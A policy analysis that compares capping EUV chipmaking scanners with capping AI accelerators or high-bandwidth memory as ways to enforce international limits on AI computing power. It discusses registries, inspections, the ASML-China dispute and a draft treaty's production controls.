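# Capping Chipmaking Machines or Capping AI Chips: Enforceability and Precision in Limits on Computing Power

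## How AI chips are made and what a cap could count

Developers train and run the largest AI models in data centres full of AI accelerators, processors designed for that work, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Very few companies can make an accelerator's main parts, so governments that wanted to slow AI could try to limit supply at the factory. A tool-level cap would limit the number or use of the machines that make advanced chips. The main candidate is the EUV scanner, which prints the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these scanners. A product-level cap would limit the output of accelerators or of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

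No international agreement caps chipmaking machines or AI chips, but people in the industry now want the means to make one possible. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A cap on chip production would be one such tool.

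### From wafer to server

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, makes the processor in Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. Volume production began in 2026, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Each processor starts as part of a wafer, a silicon disc on which a factory (a "fab") makes many chips at once. Machines add material to the wafer and strip it away in hundreds of steps. This equipment accounts for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview by the think tank IAPS.

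Lithography is the step that draws the pattern. The fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it, and loads the wafer into a scanner. The scanner projects the pattern of a mask, which works like a stencil, onto one small field of the wafer after another. Each layer of the chip needs its own mask. EUV scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and print only the most intricate layers, as ASML explains in *EUV lithography systems*. DUV scanners, older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, print the rest. They can also print fine patterns, but only by printing the same layer more than once.

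A wafer made on TSMC's 3 nm process has about 70 lithography layers, 20 of them EUV, according to the chip analyst Dylan Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. (Names like "3 nm" label a process generation; leading-edge chips are those from about 5 nm and below.) An EUV pass is one exposure of one whole wafer in an EUV scanner, so a 3 nm wafer takes about 20 passes. Each wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, the pieces of silicon that become processors. *Methodology*, the research institute Epoch AI's account of how it tracks chip components, gives a central estimate of roughly 90% for TSMC's share of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below.

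SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the memory. They start with wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), they stack DRAM dies 30–50 micrometres thick on a base die that handles the logic, and link the layers with vertical connections through the silicon, as TrendForce describes. SK Hynix has built twelve-layer stacks for HBM4, the generation that entered mass production in 2025.

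Memory complicates a scanner cap because memory makers also use EUV. TechInsights' *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis* describes SK Hynix's use of EUV as mature, while its competitors are only beginning to use it in production DRAM. Some memory products also depend on logic manufacturing. SK Hynix's HBM4 has a base die made with TSMC's logic process, according to DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration*. Samsung chose its own 4 nm process for the same part, as Asia Business Daily reported in *SK Hynix Does It Again... 'World's First' Mass Production of HBM4*.

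According to Patel, filling one gigawatt of data centre with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. At 20 EUV passes per wafer, the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million passes, and the 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. On these figures, nearly half of the EUV passes needed for an accelerator are used on wafers other than those for its main processor.

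Advanced packaging connects the processor to its memory. After one to four weeks of testing and cutting, the logic dies go into TSMC's version of the process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places them beside the HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, as Epoch AI notes in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more weeks. Some packages fail, which can ruin a good die and good memory, so the number of dies entering packaging is always somewhat higher than the number of finished accelerators.

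The supply chain is narrow up to this point, but it widens when contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build the accelerators into servers and racks. Nvidia says more than 350 factories in 30 countries work on its Vera Rubin systems.

An agreement could place its count at any of these steps.

| Step | Main firms | What an agreement could count | What can distort the count |
|---|---|---|---|
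| EUV lithography | ASML (maker); TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron (users) | Scanners delivered, scanners installed, EUV passes | Scanners differ in speed |
| Logic wafers | TSMC | Finished wafers, working dies | The same processes make phone and PC chips |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | DRAM wafers, HBM stacks, gigabytes of HBM | Stacks differ in height and speed |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Packages started, finished and scrapped | Packages hold different amounts of silicon |
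| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and many others | Accelerators installed, by serial number | Hundreds of sites |

Outsiders can only roughly estimate most of these numbers today. TSMC publishes revenue by process but not wafer counts, so Epoch AI divides the revenue by an assumed price, $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer. That gives about 400,000 wafers for the last quarter of 2025, compared with an estimate of 385,000 from Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis. The two estimates for the first quarter of that year differ by 13%. Inspectors with access to the factories could get much more accurate counts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes chain-of-custody records, in which each firm documents the transfer and storage of components, and fab inspections that include inventory audits.

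### Three ways to cap scanners

Writers on AI agreements treat chipmaking machines and chips as separate targets. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restricting access to equipment such as EUV scanners separately from inspecting fabs to enforce a maximum number of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls control over equipment and fabs the most upstream enforcement point. Of the eight proposals surveyed in Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), two include caps on chip production, and the same two include export controls on fab equipment. The survey's list of policies does not include a cap on how many machines may exist.

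That gap matters because an export control restricts who may buy a machine but doesn't limit how many are made. At Washington's urging, the Dutch government has kept EUV scanners out of China since 2019, yet ASML's total output has kept growing. A tool-level cap, as defined here, limits the world's total, and it could do so in three different ways.

The mildest option is a cap on new deliveries. Patel estimated in early 2026 that fabs already had 250 to 300 EUV scanners and that ASML could make about 70 a year. Halting deliveries completely would leave all the existing machines running. Freezing deliveries at 70 a year would still let the stock grow by about a quarter in the first year. A delivery cap would, however, restrict the expansion ASML is planning. In July the company said it would raise EUV capacity by nearly a third in each of the next two years, as Sterling and Vifflin reported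 in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (2026). By October demand was exceeding even those plans, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*.

A cap on installed scanners would limit the stock, so once the world reached the ceiling, a fab could add a scanner only if it or another fab retired one. Negotiators would have to decide how to treat scanners in storage or under repair, and which country could add a scanner when one is retired.

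The third option is a cap on use, which would give each fab or country a yearly allowance of EUV passes but not limit how many scanners a fab could own. Inspectors would need a trustworthy log or meter on every machine, while the other two caps need only a list of where the machines are.

### A correct count can miss the quantity that matters

Even a perfectly enforced cap on the number of installed scanners would let chipmaking capacity grow, because newer models process more wafers an hour. ASML's NXE:3600D handles 160 wafers an hour and its successor, the NXE:3800E, more than 220, according to van Gerven in *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*. ASML expects a stronger light source to raise this to about 330 by 2030, as Evertiq reported in *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026). If the cap were 300 scanners and owners gradually replaced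 300 of the 160-wafer model with the 330-wafer kind, capacity would roughly double without breaching the cap.

Owners may not need to replace the machines to increase output. *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that the NXE:3800E processed a little over 195 wafers an hour when ASML delivered the first one, with a further increase to come. Official ratings are also a poor guide to real output because they assume a fixed dose of light per wafer. Patel assumes only about 75 wafers an hour in practice, at 90% uptime.

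A cap on EUV passes would solve the problem of faster scanners. But even if the total number of passes stayed the same, the number used for AI chips and the computing power of each AI chip could change.

Product-level caps have the same weakness. A treaty that allowed ten million accelerators a year would allow far more computing with each new generation. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 performs 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format, and Patel puts Rubin at around 5,000 trillion. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore counts computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100. One unit is 989 trillion of these operations a second, so a Rubin chip would count as about five.

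Even this unit is imperfect. Patel compares Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, with the later Blackwell. Blackwell performs two or three times as many operations per second, but it is closer to twenty times faster when running certain large models at high speed, largely because it moves data between chips much faster. So a negotiator who has solved the counting problem still has to choose a unit, and probably has to revise it every few years.

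### Enforceability, precision and coverage

Three measures help compare the caps. Precision is AI computing's share of the production that a cap removes. Coverage is the share of all new AI computing that falls under the cap. Enforceability is the chance that inspectors detect a violation large enough to matter and that governments can stop it in time.

For a simple example, imagine that an agreement closes a group of production lines outright. They would have made 100 units of chips in a year: 30 units for AI and 70 for phones, PCs and other products. Another 10 units of AI chips come from a fab that the agreement does not reach, perhaps because it works with DUV scanners only. Then

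precision = 30 / 100 = 30%

coverage = 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%

Most real caps would let some AI chip production continue rather than close anything outright. The permitted units count toward coverage because the cap governs them too. If the agreement in the example removed the same 100 units but also licensed another 60 units of AI chips, coverage would rise to (30 + 60) / 100 = 90%. Precision would stay at 30% because the cap would remove the same units as before.

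A cap's precision depends on which buyers go without when supply shrinks, which can't be inferred from AI's share of the capped input alone. Epoch AI estimates that share at only about 11% for leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, but close to 100% for HBM in late 2025. Even in a year when AI used half of all wafers, a cap could remove mostly phone chips if AI companies outbid phone makers for the remaining wafers.

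The 10 units that escape in the example break no rule, so they lower coverage but don't affect enforceability. Enforceability is about cheating, such as a fab hiding wafers from inspectors or running its scanners beyond their allowance. The time available to respond to cheating depends on what the agreement counts. Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks between finishing a logic wafer and selling the accelerators made with its chips, so inspectors who find a false wafer record have a couple of months before the chips reach a customer. Inspectors have more time with a new EUV scanner. ASML builds it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in many planes, and then reassembles and tests it. By Patel's account this takes many months, and the scanner prints its first wafer for sale only afterward.

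## The case for capping EUV scanners

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that manufacturers make millions of AI chips a year and that the chips are easy to carry. There are only a few hundred EUV scanners, and one company, ASML, built them all. Most of the case for a tool-level cap rests on that difference. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, calls lithography the most concentrated point in the production of logic chips. ASML also ships 90% of immersion scanners, the most advanced kind of DUV machine.

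A scanner is also hard to hide. It is roughly the size of a school bus and weighs 180 tons, according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. *The Chip-Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual-Use Concerns*, from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that a scanner has more than 100,000 parts and travels in 40 freight containers. Customers cannot dismantle, move and reinstall one without ASML's direct help, according to an internal company presentation described in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report*.

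A country also could not easily find another supplier. ASML spent $9 billion and 17 years developing EUV technology (Yglesias, 2022, *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*). Chinese engineers have so far built only a prototype.

Owners also depend on ASML after delivery. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) cites a manufacturing expert who says ASML must service its machines about every six months. CNAS expects that a service ban would significantly degrade China's immersion scanners, which are DUV machines, in a year. EUV scanners are more complex, so they probably need ASML at least as much, but it is less clear how long one would run without its help.

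Supporters can also argue that a scanner count is less intrusive than a chip count. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could use the number of lithography machines in a fab to put an upper bound on the chips it can make. The bound is loose, because scanners differ in speed and most of their output may not be AI chips. But inspectors only have to find the machines and read their serial numbers, so the chipmaker can keep its designs, recipes and yields secret.

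### How a scanner registry would work

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an international register of the equipment needed to make advanced chips, with EUV scanners in the top tier. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would run the register. They want to expose secret chip production, and their quotas apply to chips rather than scanners, but the same kind of register could support a cap on scanners.

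To start the registry, ASML would declare every EUV scanner it has ever built, and each chipmaker would separately declare every scanner it holds, including any in storage or under repair. Inspectors would compare the lists and visit the machines to resolve differences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends the same order for AI chips, first locating them all and then monitoring them.

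The registry would list each scanner's serial number, model, owner, address and status. An owner could build a second machine from spare modules, so the registry could also record the serial numbers of the most important modules. Al Ramiah and colleagues put two of these in their top tier, the optics from the German company Zeiss and the lasers from Cymer, an American firm that is now part of ASML. The suppliers' delivery records would also help to catch undeclared production. Every scanner needs a set of optics and a light source, so if the suppliers had delivered 80 sets in a year and ASML had declared 70 scanners, ASML would have to show inspectors the ten spare sets.

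Before a new scanner left the Netherlands, ASML would send a delivery notice. The registry would check that the buyer had room under the ceiling, customs officers would confirm the shipment at both ends, and the buyer would confirm its arrival. Al Ramiah and colleagues want tamper-resistant records for these transfers. Inspectors could visit the site during the months of assembly and testing.

Site visits would continue after that, some without warning. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects a violation can request a surprise inspection of another member's facility, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want a similar right for AI computing. Under a cap on scanners, that right would have to extend beyond known fabs, because the suspicious site might be an ordinary-looking building with no declared scanner.

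Service records would provide a second source of evidence. ASML knows which machines its engineers visit and where it sends parts. Inspectors would question a scanner that had supposedly stood idle for a year but had used a year's worth of parts, or a working scanner that had needed no service.

Owners would have the most to gain from falsely reporting that a scanner had been scrapped. Under a cap on installed scanners, retiring one machine makes room for another, so a fab could report an old scanner as scrapped, keep it, and buy a replacement. Inspectors would need to watch the dismantling and record what happened to the optics and light source. If the owner preferred to store the machine, inspectors could seal it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities as a precedent. Under the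 same draft treaty, inspectors would continuously verify that certain AI hardware stays off, and they could do the same for a stored scanner.

Al Ramiah and colleagues list penalties for undeclared transfers that include sanctions and the loss of access to controlled equipment. Losing access would matter greatly to a chipmaker with dozens of scanners, because hiding one machine would risk the servicing of all of them. It would matter less to a government that had already decided to leave the agreement and had stockpiled parts.

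### Watching and disabling scanners from a distance

ASML already does some of this monitoring. According to its presentation, EUV scanners communicate with the company continuously, so it can detect interruptions, unusual activity and lost connections. An inspectorate could ask for a small part of that data, perhaps only whether each machine is running and where it is. A cap on EUV passes would require more data, which chipmakers would probably resist sharing, since detailed logs could reveal how much they produce and how well their processes work.

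ASML may also be able to switch scanners off. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on building superintelligent AI, writes in *Building the Pause Button* that the machines have remote kill-switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan, and concludes that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". That overstates how close the switch is to an international agreement, because a company holds it and the governments with power over that company would decide when to use it. The switch could help against a fab that broke the rules in a country without such power, but it would be much less useful if the Dutch or US government wanted the scanners to keep running. An owner who expected a shutdown might also disconnect the machine first, which ASML would notice but could not undo remotely.

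### The dispute over a scanner in China

Bloomberg reported on 19 June 2026 that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had met ASML's leaders several times and told them that one of the company's EUV scanners might have reached China. ASML denied it. Shah and colleagues reported that the company told Reuters, "ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China", and said it had never shipped any part specially designed for one either.

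ASML also circulated the presentation about its scanners in Washington, under the title "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". According to Bloomberg, as summarised by Tom's Hardware, ASML counted 314 EUV scanners in operation worldwide and 26 retired ones, and said none were in China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, once bought an EUV scanner, but it is still in the Netherlands. The Dutch government had approved an export licence for EUV technology to China in 2018, the year before it began to block such exports (van der Lugt, 2024, *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*).

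US officials told Bloomberg they had their own information that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV scanners, including special equipment for transporting them, but they declined to show the evidence because it was sensitive. The allegation therefore covered both a complete scanner and related equipment, and the count of 340 machines applies only to the scanner.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), wrote in his 10 July answers to parliament, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, that there was no cause for enforcement action at the time. But he would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence, and he declined to assess ASML's statement. An internal note accompanying the draft answers, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), describes the Bloomberg article as sharing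 "rumours".

An outsider can check very little of this. The total is plausible, since it fits Patel's estimate from early 2026 once a few months of deliveries are added. An outsider could also compare the 340 with the total EUV sales that ASML has reported to investors. That would test how many scanners ASML sold but not where they are now, because a missing machine would still appear in the sales. Checking locations would require serial numbers, addresses and permission to enter the fabs.

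The remote data have a similar limit, because only ASML and its customers can see them. They are also much better evidence about the 314 working scanners than about the 26 retired ones, which presumably no longer send any signal. ASML would have to rely on records of what owners did with the retired machines. If a scanner had gone missing, inspectors would naturally look first among the retired ones, and they could trace all 26 in a few weeks.

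ASML was also the accused party, so its critics had a reason to discount its count. The Next Web's *The US says one of ASML's top chip tools is in China* argues that the accusation makes little commercial sense, because supplying one customer would put at risk the export licence ASML's business depends on. This is a fair reason to doubt that ASML knowingly sold a scanner to China, but it is weaker evidence against diversion by a third party. A company that had lost track of a machine would have the same commercial reasons to keep quiet.

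Related equipment is even harder to rule out. Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* reports that, according to an investigation by the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur, ASML sold a component for chipmaking machines to a Chinese military research institute in 2024. The Dutch government said that not all components require a licence. The article does not suggest that the part was for an EUV scanner, but a registry of whole machines would not have recorded the sale.

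The Next Web observes that ASML had to prove a negative. An independent registry would make that much easier, at least for complete scanners. If inspectors had found all 340 machines at their declared addresses, and the suppliers' records showed that ASML had never built any others, they could rule out a complete ASML scanner in China without searching there. Resolving an allegation about parts would still depend on secret intelligence and on whether China would admit inspectors.

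A cap would also set an easier standard than the one ASML had to meet. The export ban allows China no scanners, so even one would be a serious breach, partly because Chinese engineers could study it. One undeclared scanner would add about 0.3% to a world total of 314 working machines. Inspectors enforcing a global cap could miss one or two and still do their job if they could reliably find twenty.

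### Who argues for limits this far upstream

In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Yglesias wrote that people worried about AI risk had long struggled to say what governments should do. Rules for American labs alone might give the lead to less careful Chinese competitors, and China had its own chip factories. But modern fabs everywhere needed ASML's scanners, so he thought governments might be able to regulate AI through the company.

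Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten made a more specific proposal in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* in 2026. According to van Gerven's summary in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports* (2026), they want ASML to sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, safely and under democratic control. Their main target is Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant.

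PauseAI wants an international agreement and describes ASML as a "fundamental choke point", alongside others such as Zeiss and TSMC. But its immediate requests to governments mostly concern the chips. It asks governments to find out where AI chips are now, license their use and require firmware that can enforce the licences. PauseAI treats the scanner monopoly mainly as a reason to think an agreement could work.

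The AI researcher David Krueger goes furthest, calling for governments to dismantle the supply chain for AI computing, including the most advanced fabs and the AI chips already in data centres. Governments could buy out the companies and pay a premium to anyone who handed in undeclared chips, and they might have to monitor people with the relevant expertise to prevent them from starting again in secret. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI itself, because phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years. That depends on whether fabs could still make enough phone and laptop chips without the dismantled equipment. Krueger also argues that delay makes the plan less effective, because the technology spreads and more chips go into use.

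Maheshwari and Barten would restrict who may buy a scanner, and Krueger would get rid of much of the industry that uses them. A numerical cap would instead leave the existing industry in place and limit its size. No one appears to have published a proposal for how many EUV scanners the world should have.

Negotiators would probably start with a freeze at the existing stock of about 314 working machines, because they could agree to it without deciding how much AI computing is safe. With a lower cap, someone would have to decide which fabs lose machines. Even a freeze would be expensive for ASML, which could sell scanners only as replacements. At PauseAI's figure of $200 million per machine, losing 70 sales a year would cost the company about $14 billion annually, compared with total revenue of a little over €32 billion in 2025. Capping deliveries at the current rate would cost it much less.

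### Why a Dutch export ban would not be enough

The Netherlands would struggle to impose a limit by itself, even though every EUV scanner comes from there. Van Gerven, an editor at the Dutch technology magazine *Bits&Chips*, calls Maheshwari and Barten's concerns justified but insists that only international agreements can put meaningful guardrails on AI. A Dutch ban would leave the scanners in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States running, and Dutch officials would have no right to inspect them. Withholding service would eventually slow those machines down, but it would bring the Netherlands into conflict with every government whose economy depends on them.

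Dutch law is a further obstacle. In June, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that under EU rules export control applies to all countries alike, officials judge each licence application on its merits, and the controls do not amount to an export ban. A fixed ceiling is hard to reconcile with judging applications on their merits, because officials would have to refuse any application above the limit. Maheshwari and Barten's conditions might fit somewhat better, since officials would judge the buyer.

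American power over ASML is probably the greater difficulty. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, points out that an ASML division in San Diego develops and builds the light source in every EUV scanner. Less than 1% of the company's 2025 revenue came from Europe. The Foreign Direct Product Rule also lets the US government control foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* describes how Washington earlier lowered its threshold for ASML machines from 25% American technology to zero to restrict two older DUV models.

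The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go further. According to Casteels, it would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their export controls with American ones and, if they did not, direct the US government to impose the rules itself. The Dutch government opposes this interference in its own law. In August TrendForce, citing the Dutch outlet NU.nl, reported that the bill had bipartisan support and that Dutch lobbying against it seemed unlikely to succeed.

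Terafab shows how these constraints would work in practice. The plant is planned for Texas, and The Next Web reports that ASML has already signed up to help build it. If the Dutch government refused to license the scanners, it would be denying an American company machines that contain American light sources, and the US government could retaliate in several ways.

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel argue, however, that Europe has leverage because Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep EUV scanners out of China. Casteels accepts this reasoning but objects that each European country controls its own exports, so Washington can pressure the Netherlands alone. The Netherlands would find it harder to replace American markets and parts than the United States would find it to do without Dutch consent. Van der Lugt had already argued that American pressure on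 ASML should be a European problem rather than a Dutch one. One option under debate is the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows the bloc to retaliate against economic pressure.

These limits are a strong objection to a Dutch ban but a much weaker one to an international cap. If the United States and the Netherlands both joined an agreement, either could stop ASML from supplying a violator. Draft provisions of the MATCH Act include a presumption that officials would refuse licences to maintain certain machines after delivery, and similar rules could apply to a fab that exceeded its allowance. The agreement would be at much greater risk if the United States withdrew, because the Netherlands probably could not enforce the cap alone.

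Another problem is that China may be reluctant to take part. By ASML's count it has no EUV scanners, so a freeze on the present distribution would fix its share at zero. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to see that as the existing export ban under another name, and they would probably ask for something substantial in return for letting inspectors look for hidden machines.

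## The case for capping AI accelerators or high-bandwidth memory

A cap on AI chips could offer China more than a freeze on scanners would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would let members sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval. As a member, China could buy better accelerators than its own fabs can make, as long as it installed them in data centres open to inspectors.

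More generally, supporters of a product-level cap argue that companies train large AI models on accelerators, so capping accelerators limits the hardware that raises the risk and leaves phones, cars and PCs alone. The cap's precision is close to 100% by design, apart from the accelerators that scientists use for work such as weather simulation. Phone makers might gain, because TSMC could offer them the wafers that accelerators would have used. Governments could also change a chip quota from year to year without building or scrapping a factory.

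### Article VI of the draft treaty

Under Article VI, an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would monitor key inputs and every plant that makes AI chips or might be making them. It would track chips from the fabrication of logic dies and HBM through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and transport to installation in a declared data centre. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site, and owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the inspectorate certified its destruction, which would make it harder to pass off good chips as scrap.

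A plant must stop making AI chips whenever the inspectorate cannot track its output, and may resume once tracking is possible. Scher and colleagues don't defend this rule separately, but it fits their view that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. Good records at nine plants would not make up for a tenth plant with none. The rule also gives owners a reason to let inspectors in quickly, since they lose sales while production is stopped. A plant that closes or switches to other products stays under monitoring until the inspectorate has overseen the change.

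The actual limit on output comes last and is optional. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits should let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but stop a country from stockpiling enough chips to build superintelligence soon after leaving the agreement. The draft gives no number or unit for the limit.

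Negotiators would also have to settle, in annexes, which chips count as AI chips, which plants and production steps to monitor, and how to monitor them. The definition of an AI chip may be the hardest to agree on because, as Scher and colleagues accept, no clear line separates AI chips from others. For data centres, they avoid the problem by measuring a cluster's total computing capacity, whatever chips it contains. A production quota can't avoid it so easily, because phone processors perform AI calculations too and negotiators would have to decide which products to leave out.

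Only members of the agreement would also benefit fully from the promise to leave other products alone. They could trade non-AI chips freely among themselves but would need authorisation to sell advanced ones to non-members. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with the 28 nm process or a newer one, so a phone maker in a non-member country could have trouble buying ordinary processors.

### Tighter rules for machines than for chips

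Scher and colleagues would control chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips, even in sales between members. Equipment sales would have no presumption of approval. The Executive Council would have to approve each sale unanimously, after assessing the risk that the buyer would divert the machine or leave the agreement, so either the United States or China could block the sale of a scanner.

Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that AI chips typically last only a few years, while equipment can keep producing chips for many years. They are especially worried about a country that joins, builds its own AI chip supply chain with other members' machines, and then withdraws.

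The same worry reveals a weakness in a cap on chips alone, because it limits what fabs make but not what they could make. A country with large fabs for phone processors could leave the agreement and switch some lines to accelerators, probably much faster than a country that first had to order scanners. Scher and colleagues seem to accept this, since they suggest monitoring EUV scanners as well as HBM, logic dies and the later production steps.

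If tracking chips proved infeasible, they would consider banning all new AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three of the same four researchers, describes a similar moratorium and predicts that rival states could easily verify it. That is plausible if the most advanced fabs close completely, because satellite images and electricity use can show the shutdown. But if the fabs stay open to make phone chips, inspectors still have to check that they aren't making AI chips, which is nearly the same job as enforcing a quota.

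The paper's ratings of technological readiness reflect this difference. It rates a verified fab shutdown as high, but inspections that enforce a maximum number of chips as medium, meaning that implementation would take significant effort. It also rates restrictions on scanners and other chipmaking inputs as medium, so the two kinds of cap have the same rating.

### If dangerous AI needs less computing

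AI developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computing power, which could undermine any limit on hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten examine which controls would still work despite this. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden.

For new chips, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on tracking each accelerator from the fab to a monitored data centre and denying by default any transfer outside the agreement. They expect both measures to keep working as the computing needed for a violation falls. Inspectors follow each chip, so their task is much the same whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 1,000. Thieves would need to steal fewer chips in transit, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no particular size of violation at which tracking stops working.

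They are less confident about controls on fabs, which would halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track and deny equipment to outsiders. Today, a fab for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret. That could change if a violation required less computing. At 50 working dies per wafer, for example, 100,000 single-die accelerators take 2,000 wafers, but 1,000 take only 20, which a small, inefficient plant might be able to produce.

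Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider secret fabs an urgent problem. They expect them to remain infeasible for some years and, even after that, to be easier to find than a secret data centre running the same number of chips. The search for hidden data centres would fail before the search for secret fabs. Inspectors could find most data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if operators did not deliberately conceal them, but the smaller a site is below that size, the more it looks like an ordinary building. This is a good argument for controlling production early. If no new chips can reach hidden sites, inspectors need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips to strengthen fab controls later.

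Their analysis covers only AI accelerators, not consumer graphics processors or ordinary CPUs. It also does not examine legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after inspectors found a violation.

Leaving out consumer hardware matters most for a product-level cap, whose main attraction is that it spares such products. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, their limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster would have to shrink to about 0.6 of an H100 after three years:

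16 / (3 × 3 × 3) ≈ 0.6

A few powerful gaming cards could exceed that. This is partly why the draft would also ban research into more efficient training methods. If the ban failed, governments would have to regulate gaming PCs or accept that more and more dangerous computing fell outside the cap. *Technical Requirements* says only that consumer computers would "hopefully" stay exempt. So a cap on AI chips could be very precise at first and become less so within a few years.

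### What a quota could count

A quota could count accelerators, their computing performance, their memory or the packages that combine the two.

| Unit | Who makes it | What inspectors would measure | AI chips that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Nvidia and other designers, mostly through TSMC | Finished units, by model and serial number | Any model outside the treaty's definition |
| Total processing performance | The same companies | Tested speed of each model, multiplied by units made | Chips below whatever minimum the treaty sets |
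| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks shipped, or gigabytes in them | Accelerators with on-chip or graphics memory |
| Packaged units | Mainly TSMC | Packages started, finished and scrapped | Chips in conventional packages |

Accelerators are the simplest to count, but each new generation does more computing per unit. A manufacturer could also put more dies in each unit, as Nvidia did when it joined two in Blackwell. The draft treaty would reduce this growth by restricting research into better AI chips. Without such a restriction, a cap on numbers would encourage companies to make every permitted unit as powerful as possible.

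Total processing performance, or TPP, deals with this directly. US export rules already use it. It multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP of an H100 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

Because total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, a chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both. A quota of 10 million H100-equivalents would allow 10 million H100s, or 5 million chips with twice the TPP of an H100.

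There is a small precedent for a quota measured in TPP. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case licences for some AI chip exports to China. One condition is that the total TPP exported there must not exceed half the total shipped to American customers. Because the rule compares shipments of the same product to both countries, counting chips would give the same result. The choice of unit would matter for an international quota, which would cover many different chips.

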